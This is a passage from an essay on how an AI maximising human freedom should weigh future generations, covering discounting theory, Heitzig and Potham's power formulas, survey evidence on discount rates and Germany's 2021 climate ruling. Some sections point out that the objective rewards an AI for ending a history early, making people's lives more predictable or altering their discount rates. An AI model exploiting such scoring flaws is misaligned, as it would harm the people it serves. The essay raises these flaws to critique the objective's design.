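Giving all generations equal weight can require the present one to save a very large share of its income. Under Ramsey's rule, the amount saved, multiplied by the enjoyment gained from spending one more pound, should equal the gap between present enjoyment and Bliss, the highest level possible. In his example, a family with £500 a year should save about £300. Living on the other £200 gives it 3 units of enjoyment, which is 5 short of Bliss at 8. Spending one more pound would add about 1/60 of a unit, and 300 times 1/60 is also 5. Ramsey admitted that this was far more saving than anyone would normally suggest.

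The economist Kenneth Arrow (1995), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, turns this into an argument for discounting. He considers an investment, open only to the first generation, that pays a small return forever. Without discounting, infinitely many small gains outweigh any finite loss, so however much the first generation gives up, it should give up more, as long as it keeps some of its income.

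Arrow then lets every generation invest. Without discounting, each one should save a share 1/θ of its income, where θ (theta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If a person's consumption doubles, the value of one more unit falls by a factor of 2^θ. The estimates of θ available to Arrow were 1.5 or less, so each generation should save at least two-thirds of its income. He calls this an "incredible and unacceptable strain" and tentatively settles on a pure time preference rate of about 1% a year.

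Arrow's argument shows that something is wrong with combining equal weights and a low θ, but not which of the two to change. If θ were 5, equal weights would require saving only a fifth of income. Designers could also limit how much the AI may ask any one generation to give up. If people in the basin now have 4 bits and no generation may lose more than 1, the limit excludes B and C, leaving only A.

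Arrow also models how people behave when they accept a duty to treat all generations equally but do not feel bound to sacrifice themselves completely. They then save as if they discounted the future, although each generation would like all later ones to be treated equally. This seems a good reason for an AI to ask less of people than strict equality demands, but a weaker reason for it to score a later person's options lower.

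### Infinitely many generations

If the future has no end, treating generations equally can conflict with counting every improvement. Suppose generations alternate forever between 2 and 4 bits of freedom, and the AI can raise one generation from 2 to 4. Infinitely many generations would still have 2 bits and infinitely many would still have 4, so the improved history is only a rearrangement of the original. If the order of generations makes no difference, the two histories are equally good, which contradicts the principle that every improvement makes a history better.

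Economists therefore tried a weaker form of equal treatment, which requires only that rearranging finitely many generations make no difference. Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that even this conflicts with counting every improvement if small changes in people's lives must not make the ranking jump. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed in 2003 that, even without the condition about jumps, no numerical score can both treat generations equally in this weaker sense and count every improvement.

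Their proof constructs a pair of histories for every number between 0 and 1, the second slightly better than the first. If improvements count, the better history must score higher, which leaves a gap between the two scores. Treating generations equally keeps the gaps of different pairs from overlapping. But there are more numbers between 0 and 1 than separate gaps that fit on a number line, so no scoring can satisfy both principles. A ranking without scores can, but William Zame later proved that nobody can write one down explicitly, so a programmer could not use it.

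Caring about inequality does not avoid the problem. Alcantud found in *The impossibility of social evaluations of infinite streams with strict inequality aversion* that scoring endless histories numerically is almost always incompatible with the principle that reducing inequality between generations makes a history better.

If the future has a fixed last date, the AI can avoid these contradictions by adding up the generations' freedom with equal weights. Heitzig and Potham assume that the process ends, so their formulas avoid them too. But Arrow's problem gradually reappears as the last date moves further away, because an investment that yields a small benefit for a million years can justify almost as much sacrifice as one that yields it forever.

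### Giving the present and the far future a say

Chichilnisky (1996), in *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development*, proposed a compromise for ranking endless futures. One axiom forbids a dictatorship of the present, in which events after some date never change the ranking. This rules out ordinary discounting. Another forbids a dictatorship of the future, in which no finite number of generations can make a difference, which rules out long-run averages. The ranking must also compare every pair of histories and count a gain to any generation as an improvement.

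A simple rule that satisfies all these conditions adds two parts:

score = a × (discounted average) + (1 − a) × (the level at which freedom settles in the long run)

Suppose Hold gives each resident 2 bits forever, while Pump gives 3 bits for 300 years and 1 bit from then on. With a discount factor of 0.99 a year, the discounted average is 2.9 for Pump and 2 for Hold. In the long run, Pump gives 1 bit and Hold gives 2. Hold scores higher overall if the long-run part has more than about 47% of the weight. The axioms require only that both parts have some weight, so designers would still have to choose the weight a.

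The compromise may suit freedom better than consumption. Chichilnisky reports a result by the economist Geoffrey Heal about resources that don't renew themselves. If such a resource has value only when used, her approach recommends the same plan as discounting, because nobody can keep using it forever. If the remaining stock also has value, the best plan leaves some of it untouched. Under a freedom objective, groundwater is like the second case, because it gives people options even while it stays in the ground.

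But the rule gives almost no weight to generations that are neither near nor infinitely far away. If everyone in the basin had no choices from year 1,000 to year 2,000, the discounted average would hardly change, and the long-run level would not change at all. There may also be no best plan. Suppose the residents can overpump for as long as they like and then restore the wells. Delaying the repair another year always raises the score slightly, but never making it loses the whole long-run gain. And if people eventually die out under every plan, the long-run part of the score is the same for each plan.

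Looking only at the worst-off generation treats everyone equally and needs no discount factor, but the economist Geir Asheim warns that this rule may perpetuate poverty. For example, if every generation could have 2 bits, the rule would forbid the first from accepting 1 bit so that the next two could have 5 and 8.

### Priority and sufficiency

Schmidt's proposal falls between simply summing everyone's freedom and considering only the worst off. To promote freedom, he adopts a prioritarian rule, which counts every gain in freedom but gives more weight to gains for people who have less. To respect persons, he adds that everyone, including future people, should have enough freedom.

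Prioritarian rules can rank the options differently depending on how much extra weight they give the worst off. If the AI adds up the square root of each generation's bits, B scores 6.5, A 6 and C 5.4. If it adds up minus one divided by each generation's bits, which gives the worst off more weight, A comes first with −0.75, ahead of B with −0.83 and C with −1.42.

The result also depends on what level of freedom counts as sufficient. At 3 bits, only A gives every generation enough. At 2 bits, A and B both do, and the prioritarian rule could choose between them. At 1 bit, all three do. Schmidt would still object to C if the first generation had no good justification for depriving the later ones, because he thinks people have a duty not to severely reduce others' freedom, even if those others still have enough. He gives no figure for the sufficient level, and he keeps the two criteria separate,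 so an AI would need a further rule for when they conflict.

Schmidt prefers giving extra weight to less free generations over valuing equality directly, because valuing equality can favour losses that help nobody. For example, reducing B to 2 bits for every generation would make it perfectly equal. A prioritarian sum also lets the AI score each generation separately. If the AI instead followed a rule that penalised inequality between generations, it might need to know how free people were in 1500 before it could decide what to do today.

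### A formula for inequality over time

Heitzig and Potham combine the power of successive moments into a single figure, T, with a formula much like the one they use for combining people:

T = −log₂(2^(−ηP₁) + γᵣ·2^(−ηP₂) + γᵣ²·2^(−ηP₃) + …)

P₁, P₂ and so on are the values of P at successive steps, and γᵣ is the AI's discount factor. The setting η (eta) controls aversion to inequality over time. With each generation as one step, η at 1 and no discounting, the results are:

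| History | Sum in the brackets | T |
|---|---|---|
| A (4, 4, 4) | 1/16 + 1/16 + 1/16 ≈ 0.188 | 2.42 |
| B (2, 5, 8) | 1/4 + 1/32 + 1/256 ≈ 0.285 | 1.81 |
| C (6, 4, 1) | 1/64 + 1/16 + 1/2 ≈ 0.578 | 0.79 |

A ranks first because the sum depends mostly on the generations with the least power. In B, a small gain to the first generation counts 8 times as much as the same gain to the second and 64 times as much as the same gain to the third. B ranks first if η is below about 0.53, because the aversion is then too weak to offset B's larger total.

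T is also less sensitive to the discount factor than a plain sum. If each generation has half the weight of the one before, C has the highest plain sum, but A still has the highest T. C has a higher T than A only if each generation has less than about a third of the weight of the one before.

Heitzig and Potham choose the version above because they want the AI to reduce inequality over time. Their axioms do not require this choice, since they also permit a plain discounted sum of P and a formula that favours uneven histories.

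The choice of η also affects how much each generation must save. Suppose that the number of options people have is proportional to their consumption, that there is no discounting, and that ξ, the aversion to inequality between people, is 1. T then ranks histories as Arrow's model does with θ equal to 1 + η, so his formula gives the share of income to save.

| Rule | θ in Arrow's model | Share of income to save |
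|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of bits | 1 | Everything |
| T with η = 0.5 | 1.5 | 67% |
| T with η = 1 | 2 | 50% |
| T with η = 4 | 5 | 20% |

Most people would still consider saving half of all income too much. A designer who wants equal weights without heavy sacrifices could raise η instead of lowering γᵣ. This works because saving makes later generations better off than earlier ones, and a high η gives little weight to people who already have a lot. If later generations were going to be worse off, a high η would require more sacrifice from the present generation.

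### A history that stops

The objective tends to favour histories that stop early. This follows from the formula for T, though Heitzig and Potham do not discuss it. If A continues for a fourth generation that also has 4 bits, the sum in the brackets rises from 3/16 to 4/16, and T falls from 2.42 to 2. A fourth generation with 8 bits would also lower T, to about 2.39.

The cause is an axiom much like the one that makes P rise when people disappear. Under this axiom, adding a final moment at which everyone has unlimited power changes nothing, so adding a moment with any less power makes the history worse.

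Whether an AI would act on this depends on how its world model represents the end of the history. If the history stops, or continues with an empty list of people, nothing more is added to the sum, so ending early improves the score. If the missing generation is instead represented as people with 0 bits, it adds 1 to the sum, and A with a missing fourth generation scores about −0.25, which is much worse than continuing with 4 bits.

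Giving every history the same number of steps, with 0 bits wherever nobody exists, would therefore remove the incentive to stop. But it would also treat not existing as being as bad as living without any choice, a controversial position in population ethics. Dividing the sum by the number of generations avoids that position, and the fourth generation with 4 bits would no longer lower the score. However, the AI would then gain by ending the history just before a generation with only 1 bit.

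### Uncertain histories

An AI can rarely be sure which history its actions will produce. Heitzig and Potham therefore score a plan by combining the T of every history that might follow:

L = −log₂(average of 2^(−ρT))

The average weights each history by its probability, and ρ (rho) sets the aversion to uncertainty. With ρ at 1, a plan certain to give a T of 2 scores 2, while a plan with equal chances of 0 and 4 has the same average T but scores only 0.91. As with inequality over time, the axioms would also allow indifference to uncertainty or a preference for it. Heitzig and Potham choose aversion because they want the AI to reduce uncertainty.

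A small risk of a bad history can dominate a plan's score. With ρ at 1, a plan with a 1% chance of a T of 0 cannot score above about 6.6, however good the other 99% is. An AI would therefore prefer a guaranteed 7 bits to a 99% chance of 1,000 bits and a 1% chance of 0. This caution may be welcome when the bad outcome is losing all freedom for good, but over centuries nearly every plan carries some such risk. An AI could also raise its score by making later people's lives more predictable.

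Setting ρ to 1 is convenient because only then can the AI calculate L one step at a time from the L of the states that may follow. But it also makes the AI treat risk and inequality alike. For example, a 50% chance that a generation will have 0 bits adds as much to the total as half a generation that certainly has 0 bits. People who dislike inequality between generations do not necessarily dislike risk to the same degree.

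### People first or lifetimes first?

In Heitzig and Potham's approach, the AI calculates P for everyone together at each moment and then combines the moments. It could instead calculate how much power each person has over a lifetime and then combine the lifetimes.

Suppose two residents either take turns controlling the basin's water over two periods, or one of them controls it throughout. Whoever is in control has 4 bits, and the other has 0. If the AI first combines the people within each period, both arrangements get the same score, because each period contains one person with 4 bits and one with 0. If it first combines each person's periods over their lifetime, with ξ at 2 and η at 1, taking turns scores −1.2 and permanent control scores −2.0. With both settings at 1, the order of combining makes no difference.

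Lifetimes seem the better unit for judging fairness between people, since a year without power is not as bad as a life without it. Schmidt also finds it more plausible to compare freedom over lifetimes than at single moments, though he sets the point aside. Heitzig and Potham give practical reasons for their order. P lets one compare the power of whole generations, or of humanity and AI, and the AI can use a transformed version of P as the reward it learns from at each step. Their order is more common in climate and growth economics, while philosophers more often start with lifetimes.

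Scoring each person's lifetime first causes problems over several centuries. If the AI gives a person born in year 300 a score of 0 bits for every year before birth, that person appears to have been powerless for 300 years. If it counts only the years in which each person is alive, a long life scores lower than a short one with the same freedom each year. With η at 1 and no discounting, 40 years at 4 bits score −1.3, while 80 years at 4 bits score −2.3. Averaging over the years of each life would remove this penalty, but then living longer would add nothing to the score.

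### No decline from today's level

Designers could avoid maximising any of these totals by using Heitzig and Potham's limit, which keeps expected long-term power at or above today's level. With ρ at 1, it permits an action if

average of 2^(−L) from the next step on ≤ 2^(−ηP) / (1 − γᵣ)

Here P is the current generation's power, and lower numbers mean more power. The right-hand side is the total that would result if power stayed at the current level forever. This total would be infinite if every generation had equal weight, so the rule needs either a discount factor below 1 or a fixed number of generations.

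If the AI weights generations equally and applies the rule to the three histories while the first generation is alive, it compares the power of the later two generations with that of two more generations at the first generation's level. A passes because power stays the same, and B passes because power rises. C fails because its later generations have 4 bits and 1 bit, which is worse than 6 bits each.

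The rule does not protect every generation, though. A history of 2, 5, 5 and 1 bits passes in the first generation because the two gains outweigh the final loss. When the AI applies the rule again in the second generation, the level to maintain has risen to 5 bits, so the same history fails. If the loss is unavoidable by then, the rule permits no action. The level can also fall. If an earthquake leaves a generation with 1 bit, the rule then requires the AI to maintain only 1 bit and does not require it to help people recover.

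Amartya Sen proposed a similar idea for people in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). In 1987, a United Nations commission had defined sustainable development as meeting present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. Sen argued that people have values as well as needs, and proposed "sustainable freedom", which means preserving and, where possible, expanding people's freedoms today without compromising the ability of future generations to have similar or more freedom.

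Both approaches start from what people have now, and neither requires the large sacrifices that maximising a total can require. But Sen's principle has no discount factor, and under it freedom should increase where possible, whereas the AI's limit can be met without any improvement. Under Sen's principle, a long stretch of high power in the near future cannot make up for a later loss, whereas it can in the history of 2, 5, 5 and 1 bits.

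Writers also differ on whether one freedom can replace another. Chichilnisky asks whether replacing all the trees on the planet with equally valuable capital would count as sustainable development, and expects that many people, but few economists, would say no. Sen's example is the spotted owl, which people may have reason to preserve even if losing it would hardly affect their standard of living. In Heitzig and Potham's measure, seeing an owl in the wild is one possible goal among many, so an AI could let the owl die out and make up the lost bits elsewhere. Sen would have the public decide through discussion which freedoms matter most, but people in year 300 cannot take part in today's discussion.

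## How do people value their own futures, and should an AI copy them?

Every rule for weighing generations contains a number that somebody has to choose. Designers who don't trust their own judgement could instead measure how people already trade the present against the future, and have the AI copy them. Economists seldom do this for decisions that affect later generations. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) points out that they could ask living people how to treat later ones, but in practice they choose the discount rate themselves. But there is plenty of data on how people treat their own futures, and some on how they treat other people's.

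### Steep discounts

In a typical experiment, people choose between a sum of money now and a larger sum later. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) cites a meta-analysis in which adults discounted by about 33% a year on average, so that £133 in a year's time was worth as much to them as £100 now. An AI that copied this rate would have an effective horizon of about four years. Economists who model whole economies use rates of around 5%, which gives a horizon of 21 years. The estimates for individuals are very uncertain and depend on context; for instance, people are less patient about their health than about money.

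The discount rate also tends to fall as the delay grows. Someone who wants a large reward for waiting one year may ask much less to extend a nine-year wait to ten. This can lead people to abandon their own plans, but the evidence for this is mixed. Jackson and Yariv (2011) note in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that many people choose consistently in simple laboratory tasks, while models that assume inconsistent choices do well at explaining how much people save and exercise.

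A rate measured in this way differs from pure time preference. People may take the money now because they are short of cash, expect to be richer later or doubt that the experimenter will pay. Frederick (2006), in *Valuing future life and future lives*, distinguishes discounting an outcome because it will bring less benefit from discounting the benefit itself. *Time Preference and Tax Burden Acceptance* (2026) used a standard test of patience in a large Japanese survey, which also asked how much consumption tax people would accept now to avoid a 40% rate in 30 years. The paper treats the test result as a mixture of time preference and related habits of thought. An AI that copied the measured rate could give less weight to outcomes 300 years away because the people tested were short of cash.

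### How people see their later selves

People may discount steeply partly because they feel only loosely connected to the person they will become. In 2011, the psychologist Hal Hershfield and colleagues showed some volunteers a digitally aged image of their own face and others an image of their current face. When the volunteers then divided an imaginary $1,000 among several uses, those who had seen the aged face put $172 towards retirement, while the others put in $80.

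The same year, Daniel Bartels and Oleg Urminsky told some graduating students that this stage of life changes who people are, and others that it hardly does. The students told to expect change were less willing to wait for a larger reward. But Frederick found no relation between how similar people expected to be to their later selves and how steeply they discounted future rewards.

People also underestimate how much they will change. In 2013, Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson compared the changes people expected over the next ten years with the changes people ten years older reported over the last ten. Across studies of more than 19,000 people, the expected changes were consistently smaller. In one test, people would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago.

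These results are a reason for an AI not to copy people's rates too faithfully, even for decisions about their own lives. If a picture can double what someone sets aside, the measured rate depends heavily on the circumstances. An AI that had to follow each person's rate could also make its task easier by changing the rate. And because people underestimate how much they will change, they may give up options they would later want.

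### Paying to keep options open

Attitudes to money may be a poor guide to attitudes to options. Jiwoong Shin and Dan Ariely (2004) had people play a computer game in which they earned money by clicking inside rooms behind three doors. Players had a limited number of clicks, and switching rooms used one up. In one version, a door disappeared if a player ignored it for long enough. Players of that version switched rooms more often to keep the doors open and earned less, although the rooms paid the same on average.

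People can also be less content when their options stay open. Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert (2002) let photography students keep one of their two best prints. Some had to decide for good, while others could swap the print during the next few days. Those who could swap liked their print less afterwards, and students asked to predict the effect did not expect it.

An AI that judged the value of options by how hard people try to keep them would probably keep too many open. The experiment with the prints matters mainly for interpreting Glisic's survey of how free people feel, since people's answers may partly reflect how satisfied they are.

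### Lives saved now or in a century

People might save little for themselves and still want to protect later generations. In *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994) tested this by surveying about 3,000 American households. Each respondent chose between two pollution programmes that cost the same, such as one that would save 100 lives now and one that would save 200 lives in 25 years. By varying the numbers, they estimated how many lives saved later the median respondent considered equivalent to one life saved today.

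| Delay | Later lives equivalent to one today | Discount rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.3 | 16.8% |
| 10 years | 3 | 11.2% |
| 25 years | 6 | 7.4% |
| 50 years | 11 | 4.8% |
| 100 years | 45 | 3.8% |

Almost half of the respondents preferred saving 100 people now to saving 7,000 in a century, but about one in ten chose the later programme even when it saved fewer people. Over five years, the median discount rate for lives was close to the median for money, which was 20%.

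The reasons people gave make these rates hard to use. Among people who always chose saving lives now over saving them in 25 or 50 years, 31% expected better technology to save people in the future anyway, and 15% said the future was uncertain. Neither group necessarily gave future lives less weight, since both doubted that the later programme was needed or would work. Another 32% said that one should live day by day, which is closer to pure time preference. Parents of children under 18 discounted long delays more steeply than other people, and Cropper and colleagues suggest this is because parents want to protect their children while they are still children.

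Frederick (2003) gave 401 people differently worded versions of such questions, and the implied rates varied widely, depending on whether the wording brought to mind considerations such as uncertainty. In many versions, people showed no preference for the present generation. This undermines any single figure from Cropper's table as a measure of what the public wants.

Selfishness does not seem to be the main reason people prefer earlier benefits. Barnfield (2024), in *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, asked 2,405 people in the United Kingdom to choose between pairs of life-saving policies that differed in cost, purpose, number of lives saved and delay. People preferred earlier benefits, but their support showed no extra drop at the point where they would probably be dead. Among those aged 20 to 34, lengthening the delay from 50 to 65 years lowered the chance that they chose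 a policy by 4 percentage points. Lengthening it from 65 to 100 years, when most of them would be dead either way, lowered it by 12 points.

People also much preferred saving 100,000 lives in the far future to saving 500 within their own lifetime. Barnfield suspects that people mostly doubt whether governments will deliver distant benefits. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) likewise connect concern for later generations with people's certainty that an action will help those generations. If that is right, the doubt, like the risk of extinction, belongs in the AI's world model rather than its discount factor.

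All these choices were hypothetical. Researchers at Stanford and Harvard have registered an experiment, *Positive Time Preference and Intergenerational Equity*, that gives people an incentive to answer carefully. Participants divide resources over time between people of different ages, and the researchers compare these choices with those the participants make for themselves.

### What experts recommend

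Another approach is to ask experts. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed over 200 academics who had published on discounting about the rate a government should use for projects with effects over more than 100 years. The median answer was 2% a year, and 92% of the experts would accept some rate between 1% and 3%.

The 2% figure doesn't suit a freedom objective, because part of it usually reflects an expectation that later people will be richer and gain less from an extra pound. An objective with inequality aversion already gives less weight to gains for people who have more, so copying the 2% would count that twice. The experts' answers on pure time preference are closer to what the AI needs. The most common answer was 0, the median was 0.5% and the mean was 1.1%.

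Nesje, Freeman and colleagues later compared the reasoning of philosophers and economists. *Meta-emulation* (2025) finds that the experts in the two surveys largely agree. It contrasts both surveys, which are about long-run public decisions, with a much larger sample of short-run private decisions.

### Which rate would the AI copy?

In *Freedom Is All We Need*, Glisic asks about the "time value of freedom": if an AI could give someone much more freedom in five years by taking away a little today, what discount rate should it use? Glisic wonders whether each person's own preference could set the rate. Jacob Cannell suggests giving an AI that would otherwise save forever the same discount rate as humans, so that it lets people spend.

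Cannell adds that matching people's discount rates too closely would defeat the purpose. The argument that more power helps with almost any goal applies to the distant future, and a steep discount gives the distant future little weight. At 33% a year, power ten years from now gets about 6% of its full weight.

People also don't share a single discount rate that an AI could copy. Under the rule that scores each basin resident as minus one divided by their number of options, Hold scores best only at discount rates below about 0.23% a year.

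| Rate to copy | Per year | Weight of year 300 | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults choosing for themselves, average | 33% | almost 0 | Pump |
| Models of whole economies | 5% | 0.0000004 | Pump |
| Public, lives saved in 100 years, median | 3.8% | 0.00001 | Pump |
| Experts on pure time preference, mean | 1.1% | 0.04 | Pump |
| Experts on pure time preference, median | 0.5% | 0.22 | Pump |
| Experts on pure time preference, most common answer | 0 | 1 | Hold |

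A designer who wanted to avoid a value judgement by using data would still make one by choosing a row.

### Averaging people who disagree

Glisic's idea gives each person a separate discount rate, but the AI has to make one decision about the basin's groundwater. Suppose half the residents discount at 1% a year and half at 5%. The AI could average the two rates and use 3%. Or it could calculate the weight each resident gives to a particular year and average those weights. The last column of the table shows the constant rate that would give the same average weight.

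| Year | Weight at 1% | Weight at 5% | Average weight | Equivalent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 3.0% |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.008 | 0.19 | 1.7% |
| 300 | 0.05 | almost 0 | 0.025 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.007 | almost 0 | 0.0035 | 1.1% |

The equivalent rate falls because people who discount at 5% contribute a shrinking share of the total. By year 100, the patient half supplies 98% of it. *Gamma Discounting* (Weitzman, 2001) applied this reasoning to the answers of 2,160 economists. Even if they all believed in a constant rate, the spread of their opinions would make the group's rate decline significantly over time. The same mathematics applies to an uncertain yearly risk of extinction.

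The choice of what to average can change the result several times over. Dong, Tol and Wang (2025), in *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon*, used survey data on the patience and risk-taking of 79,273 people in 76 countries to calculate the social cost of carbon, the damage done by emitting one more tonne. The cost was $5.4 a tonne when they used everyone's average preferences, but $30.5 when they calculated a cost for each person and averaged the results.

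But the median person's figure was only about $7, and about three-quarters of respondents had figures below the average. A majority vote would therefore give a very different answer from an average. The calculation also extrapolates far beyond the data. Respondents answered a general question about patience and a series of questions about waiting one year. Dong and colleagues then scaled the answers to fit the range of the experts Drupp and colleagues surveyed.

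Dong and colleagues describe the long-run outcome of averaging as a "dictatorship of the patient". This is true of comparisons between distant years, but less so of comparisons with the present. Suppose 1% of the basin's residents do not discount at all and everyone else discounts at 5%. The 1% contribute nearly all the weight of year 300, so they alone decide how it compares with year 400. But year 300 has only a hundredth of today's weight, so the AI would choose Pump.

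Averaging weights also makes more sense for some disagreements than for others. If residents disagree because their estimates of the same fact differ, such as the yearly risk that everyone in the basin will die, the AI should pool their evidence into a better estimate. As the estimate improves, the spread in their rates narrows and the group's rate declines less. If they disagree about how much later people matter, more evidence will not bring their rates together.

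### Plans that a group abandons

A declining discount rate can make a group reverse its plans even if each member is consistent. Suppose a reserve of water can provide ten extra livelihoods in year 100, or fifteen if it refills until year 120. Half of the residents again discount at 1% and half at 5%. If an AI averages their weights, the ten livelihoods are worth 1.9 today and the fifteen are worth 2.3, so it plans to wait. In year 100, it averages the weights again. The ten are now worth 10 and the fifteen are worth 9.0, so it uses the water immediately. Neither type of resident has changed its view, because the patient ones favour waiting at both dates and the impatient ones never do.

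Jackson and Yariv proved that this problem is general. If people's discount factors differ, any method of combining their preferences that always follows them when they agree must be time-inconsistent, unless it copies one person. Voting does not help, because majorities can prefer plan A to B, B to C and C to A. In laboratory experiments, they asked people to choose on behalf of others whose discount factors differed. Three-quarters of these planners favoured the present in a way that led to reversals, and fewer than 2% were consistent.

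The proof assumes that each person's influence stays constant over time. *Collective Intertemporal Choice* (Millner and Heal, 2016) shows that a group can be consistent if that influence changes. Each person's weight must be multiplied every year by their own discount factor. In the basin, the impatient half's share of the influence would fall from 50% to about 2% after a century.

Millner and Heal use an example of twins who inherit a fortune at 60 to show why it can be fair to let an impatient person's influence shrink over time. The planner gives equal shares to Ada, who is impatient, and Bertha, who is patient. After ten years, Ada has spent much more of her share than Bertha has. If the planner then gave the twins equal influence over what is left, it would take money from Bertha and give it to Ada. Letting Ada's influence shrink avoids this, and she has no complaint because she has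 already enjoyed her share.

An impatient resident born in year 90 has not enjoyed anything in advance, so the same justification for giving her less influence does not apply. Millner and Heal accept that influence may well stay the same from date to date when different generations make the decisions. An AI that gave this resident less influence would keep its plan consistent, but it would treat her as though she had already received her share.

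Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, reaches a similar result for AI agents that serve several people or goals. An agent needs a record of the past to combine different discount factors consistently, because a reward that depends only on the current state is not enough. In one example, an agent adds up the value of work, which it discounts slowly, and play, which it discounts quickly. Its best plan is to play once and then work forever, which is worth 3.20. But each day it makes the same calculation, so it plays again and postpones the work, which is worth only 1.00.

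Pitis doesn't recommend perfect consistency, because it would let the first generation decide for all the others. He proposes "historical discounting", in which the agent follows a moving average of past and present preferences, so older preferences gradually lose influence. In a version of the example where the agent comes to value occasional play, one setting gave the first decision-maker 3.105 out of a possible 3.200, and the agent still moved to the newer preferences later. This is a sensible compromise between generations that take turns making decisions, but it does less for people in year 300 if the groundwater is gone before their preferences enter the average.

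### Is a later self like another person?

Copying private discount rates would be easier to defend if a person's later self were like someone else. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and character. These usually weaken over time, so a woman of 25 may have less reason to care about herself at 75 than about herself at 26. Frederick's thesis, *Discounting, Time Preference, and Identity*, discusses a stronger view, in which the stages of one life are as separate as different people. On that view, discounting one's own future is much like discounting somebody else's.

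Suppose a farmer empties her own well at 30 and has no water at 60. Most people think it wrong to take a neighbour's water without asking, so if her later self is like a neighbour, she has done something wrong. Parfit drew this conclusion, arguing that we should not do to our future selves what it would be wrong to do to others. One could instead assume that she may neglect her later self and conclude that the residents may neglect people in year 300. But Parfit's argument gives an AI a reason to be cautious about steep private discount rates, for instance by warning the farmer or keeping a small reserve for her unless she objects.

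Weakening connections also do not explain a discount that continues for centuries. After the farmer dies, nobody shares her memories or intentions, whether they live in year 100 or year 300. This may be a reason for her to favour herself over both, but not to favour one over the other. Yet the people in Barnfield's experiment kept discounting past the point when they expected to be dead.

The case for letting her discount her own future is that she makes the decision, enjoys the water and lives with the dry well. If she regrets the choice at 50, she can use what remains differently. Under Pump, today's residents get the extra livelihoods and other people lose theirs. People in year 300 have not agreed to this, cannot object in time and receive nothing in return. Her right to run her own life does not include a right to make that exchange for them.

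Living people still have to make decisions that affect later people, since nobody else can make them yet. That is a good reason to ask the living what they think later people are owed, as the better surveys do, but not to copy how the living handle their own money.

The difference between discounting one's own future and discounting other people's welfare matters even among people alive at the same time. The essay *“Future generations” are already here* (2012) considers a pure discount rate of 3% a year applied to everyone by calendar date. With 25 years between generations, the lifetime welfare of people over 50 counts twice as much as their children's and four times as much as their grandchildren's. But a grandmother can discount her own old age at 3% a year without thinking that her grandchildren matter a quarter as much as she does.

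An AI could respect people's private discount rates by applying each person's rate only within that person's life, counting from a fixed age instead of from today. It would also scale the weights so that every life has the same total, because otherwise impatient people would count for less. A woman born in year 270 who discounts at 5% would then get more of her freedom early in life, and her life as a whole would count as much as one lived today. The AI would have to score whole lifetimes, which is difficult, and forecast how patient people will be in year 300.

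## May living people be restricted to keep later people free?

If the AI chooses Hold, it has to stop today's residents from pumping water they could easily reach. Each of them then has four livelihoods to choose from instead of eight, for the sake of people they will never meet. Governments face the same kind of conflict over the climate, and in 2021 Germany's highest court decided a climate case by asking how freedom should be shared over time.

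### A limited budget of emissions

Germany's Climate Change Act of 2019 required greenhouse gas emissions to fall to at least 55% below their 1990 level by 2030. It set yearly limits up to 2030 and required the government to set later limits in 2025. People from Germany, Bangladesh and Nepal, some of them children, complained that the Act allowed too many emissions too soon. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021) and the reasons published with them explain why the judges unanimously found part of the Act unconstitutional.

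The argument starts from a carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit without exceeding a given temperature limit. This amount is fixed because carbon dioxide is so hard to remove from the air that total emissions largely determine how far the planet warms. Germany's environmental advisers put the country's remaining budget at 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020 onwards, assuming a limit of 1.75°C, a 67% chance of staying below it, and a German share equal to the country's share of world population. The Act allowed just over 6 billion tonnes by 2030, and the rest would barely last another year.

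Article 20a of the constitution obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, partly for future generations. The judges read this as a duty to stop global warming, which carries more weight as the planet warms. Later parliaments would therefore have to forbid more and more activities that cause emissions, and almost everything people do causes some. A generous emissions limit today thus reduces later freedom in law as well as in fact. The state had to justify this effect immediately, because nobody could undo it afterwards.

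How much freedom people lose later depends on how long they have to prepare. A ban on petrol cars is a much smaller loss where there are already good alternatives. Suppose the basin's residents use 10 units of groundwater a year and have 100 units left above a reserve they must leave. Ignoring rainfall, they can cut their use evenly to zero over 20 years if they start now, but over only two years if they carry on as before for nine years first. The German complainants called such an abrupt cut an "emergency stop".

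### What the judges required

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court described fundamental rights, which include a general freedom of action, as "intertemporal guarantees of freedom". These rights protect people against a state that pushes the burden of cutting emissions one-sidedly into the future. One generation may not use up much of the carbon budget while making little effort to cut emissions, if this leaves later generations with drastic cuts and serious losses of freedom. The court did not say what share of the effort each generation should bear.

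They also did not find the limits up to 2030 too high. The estimated global budget for 1.5°C was 420 billion tonnes, and one source of uncertainty alone could change it by 400 billion in either direction. Nor did they find that the state had failed in its duty to protect life and health. According to a policy brief from the Ecologic Institut, a research institute, the case was not about German climate policy in general. The Act lacked a path for the years after 2030 that was detailed enough for people to plan careers, buildings and technologies around it. The existing limits stayed in force, and parliament had until the end of 2022 to add the missing path.

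The judges let parliament set the yearly amounts itself or give the government criteria for setting them. Parliament could not simply approve whatever the government proposed, because such important choices needed a public debate and a law. The law did not have to cover every year up to 2050 at once, since fixing a path too early could rule out better solutions. But the judges kept the power to check the result, because elections reward short-term thinking and later generations have no vote.

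Only living people can invoke this intertemporal protection. Under German law, the state must protect future generations, but people not yet born have no fundamental rights, so nobody can bring a complaint for them. Environmental associations also failed when they complained on behalf of nature. The successful complainants expected to face the restrictions after 2030 themselves. Complainants from Bangladesh and Nepal lost because German restrictions would not apply to them. By this reasoning, a ten-year-old in the basin could challenge a plan that empties the wells in 30 years, but if the plan took 300 years, nobody alive today could challenge it.

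### Later cases

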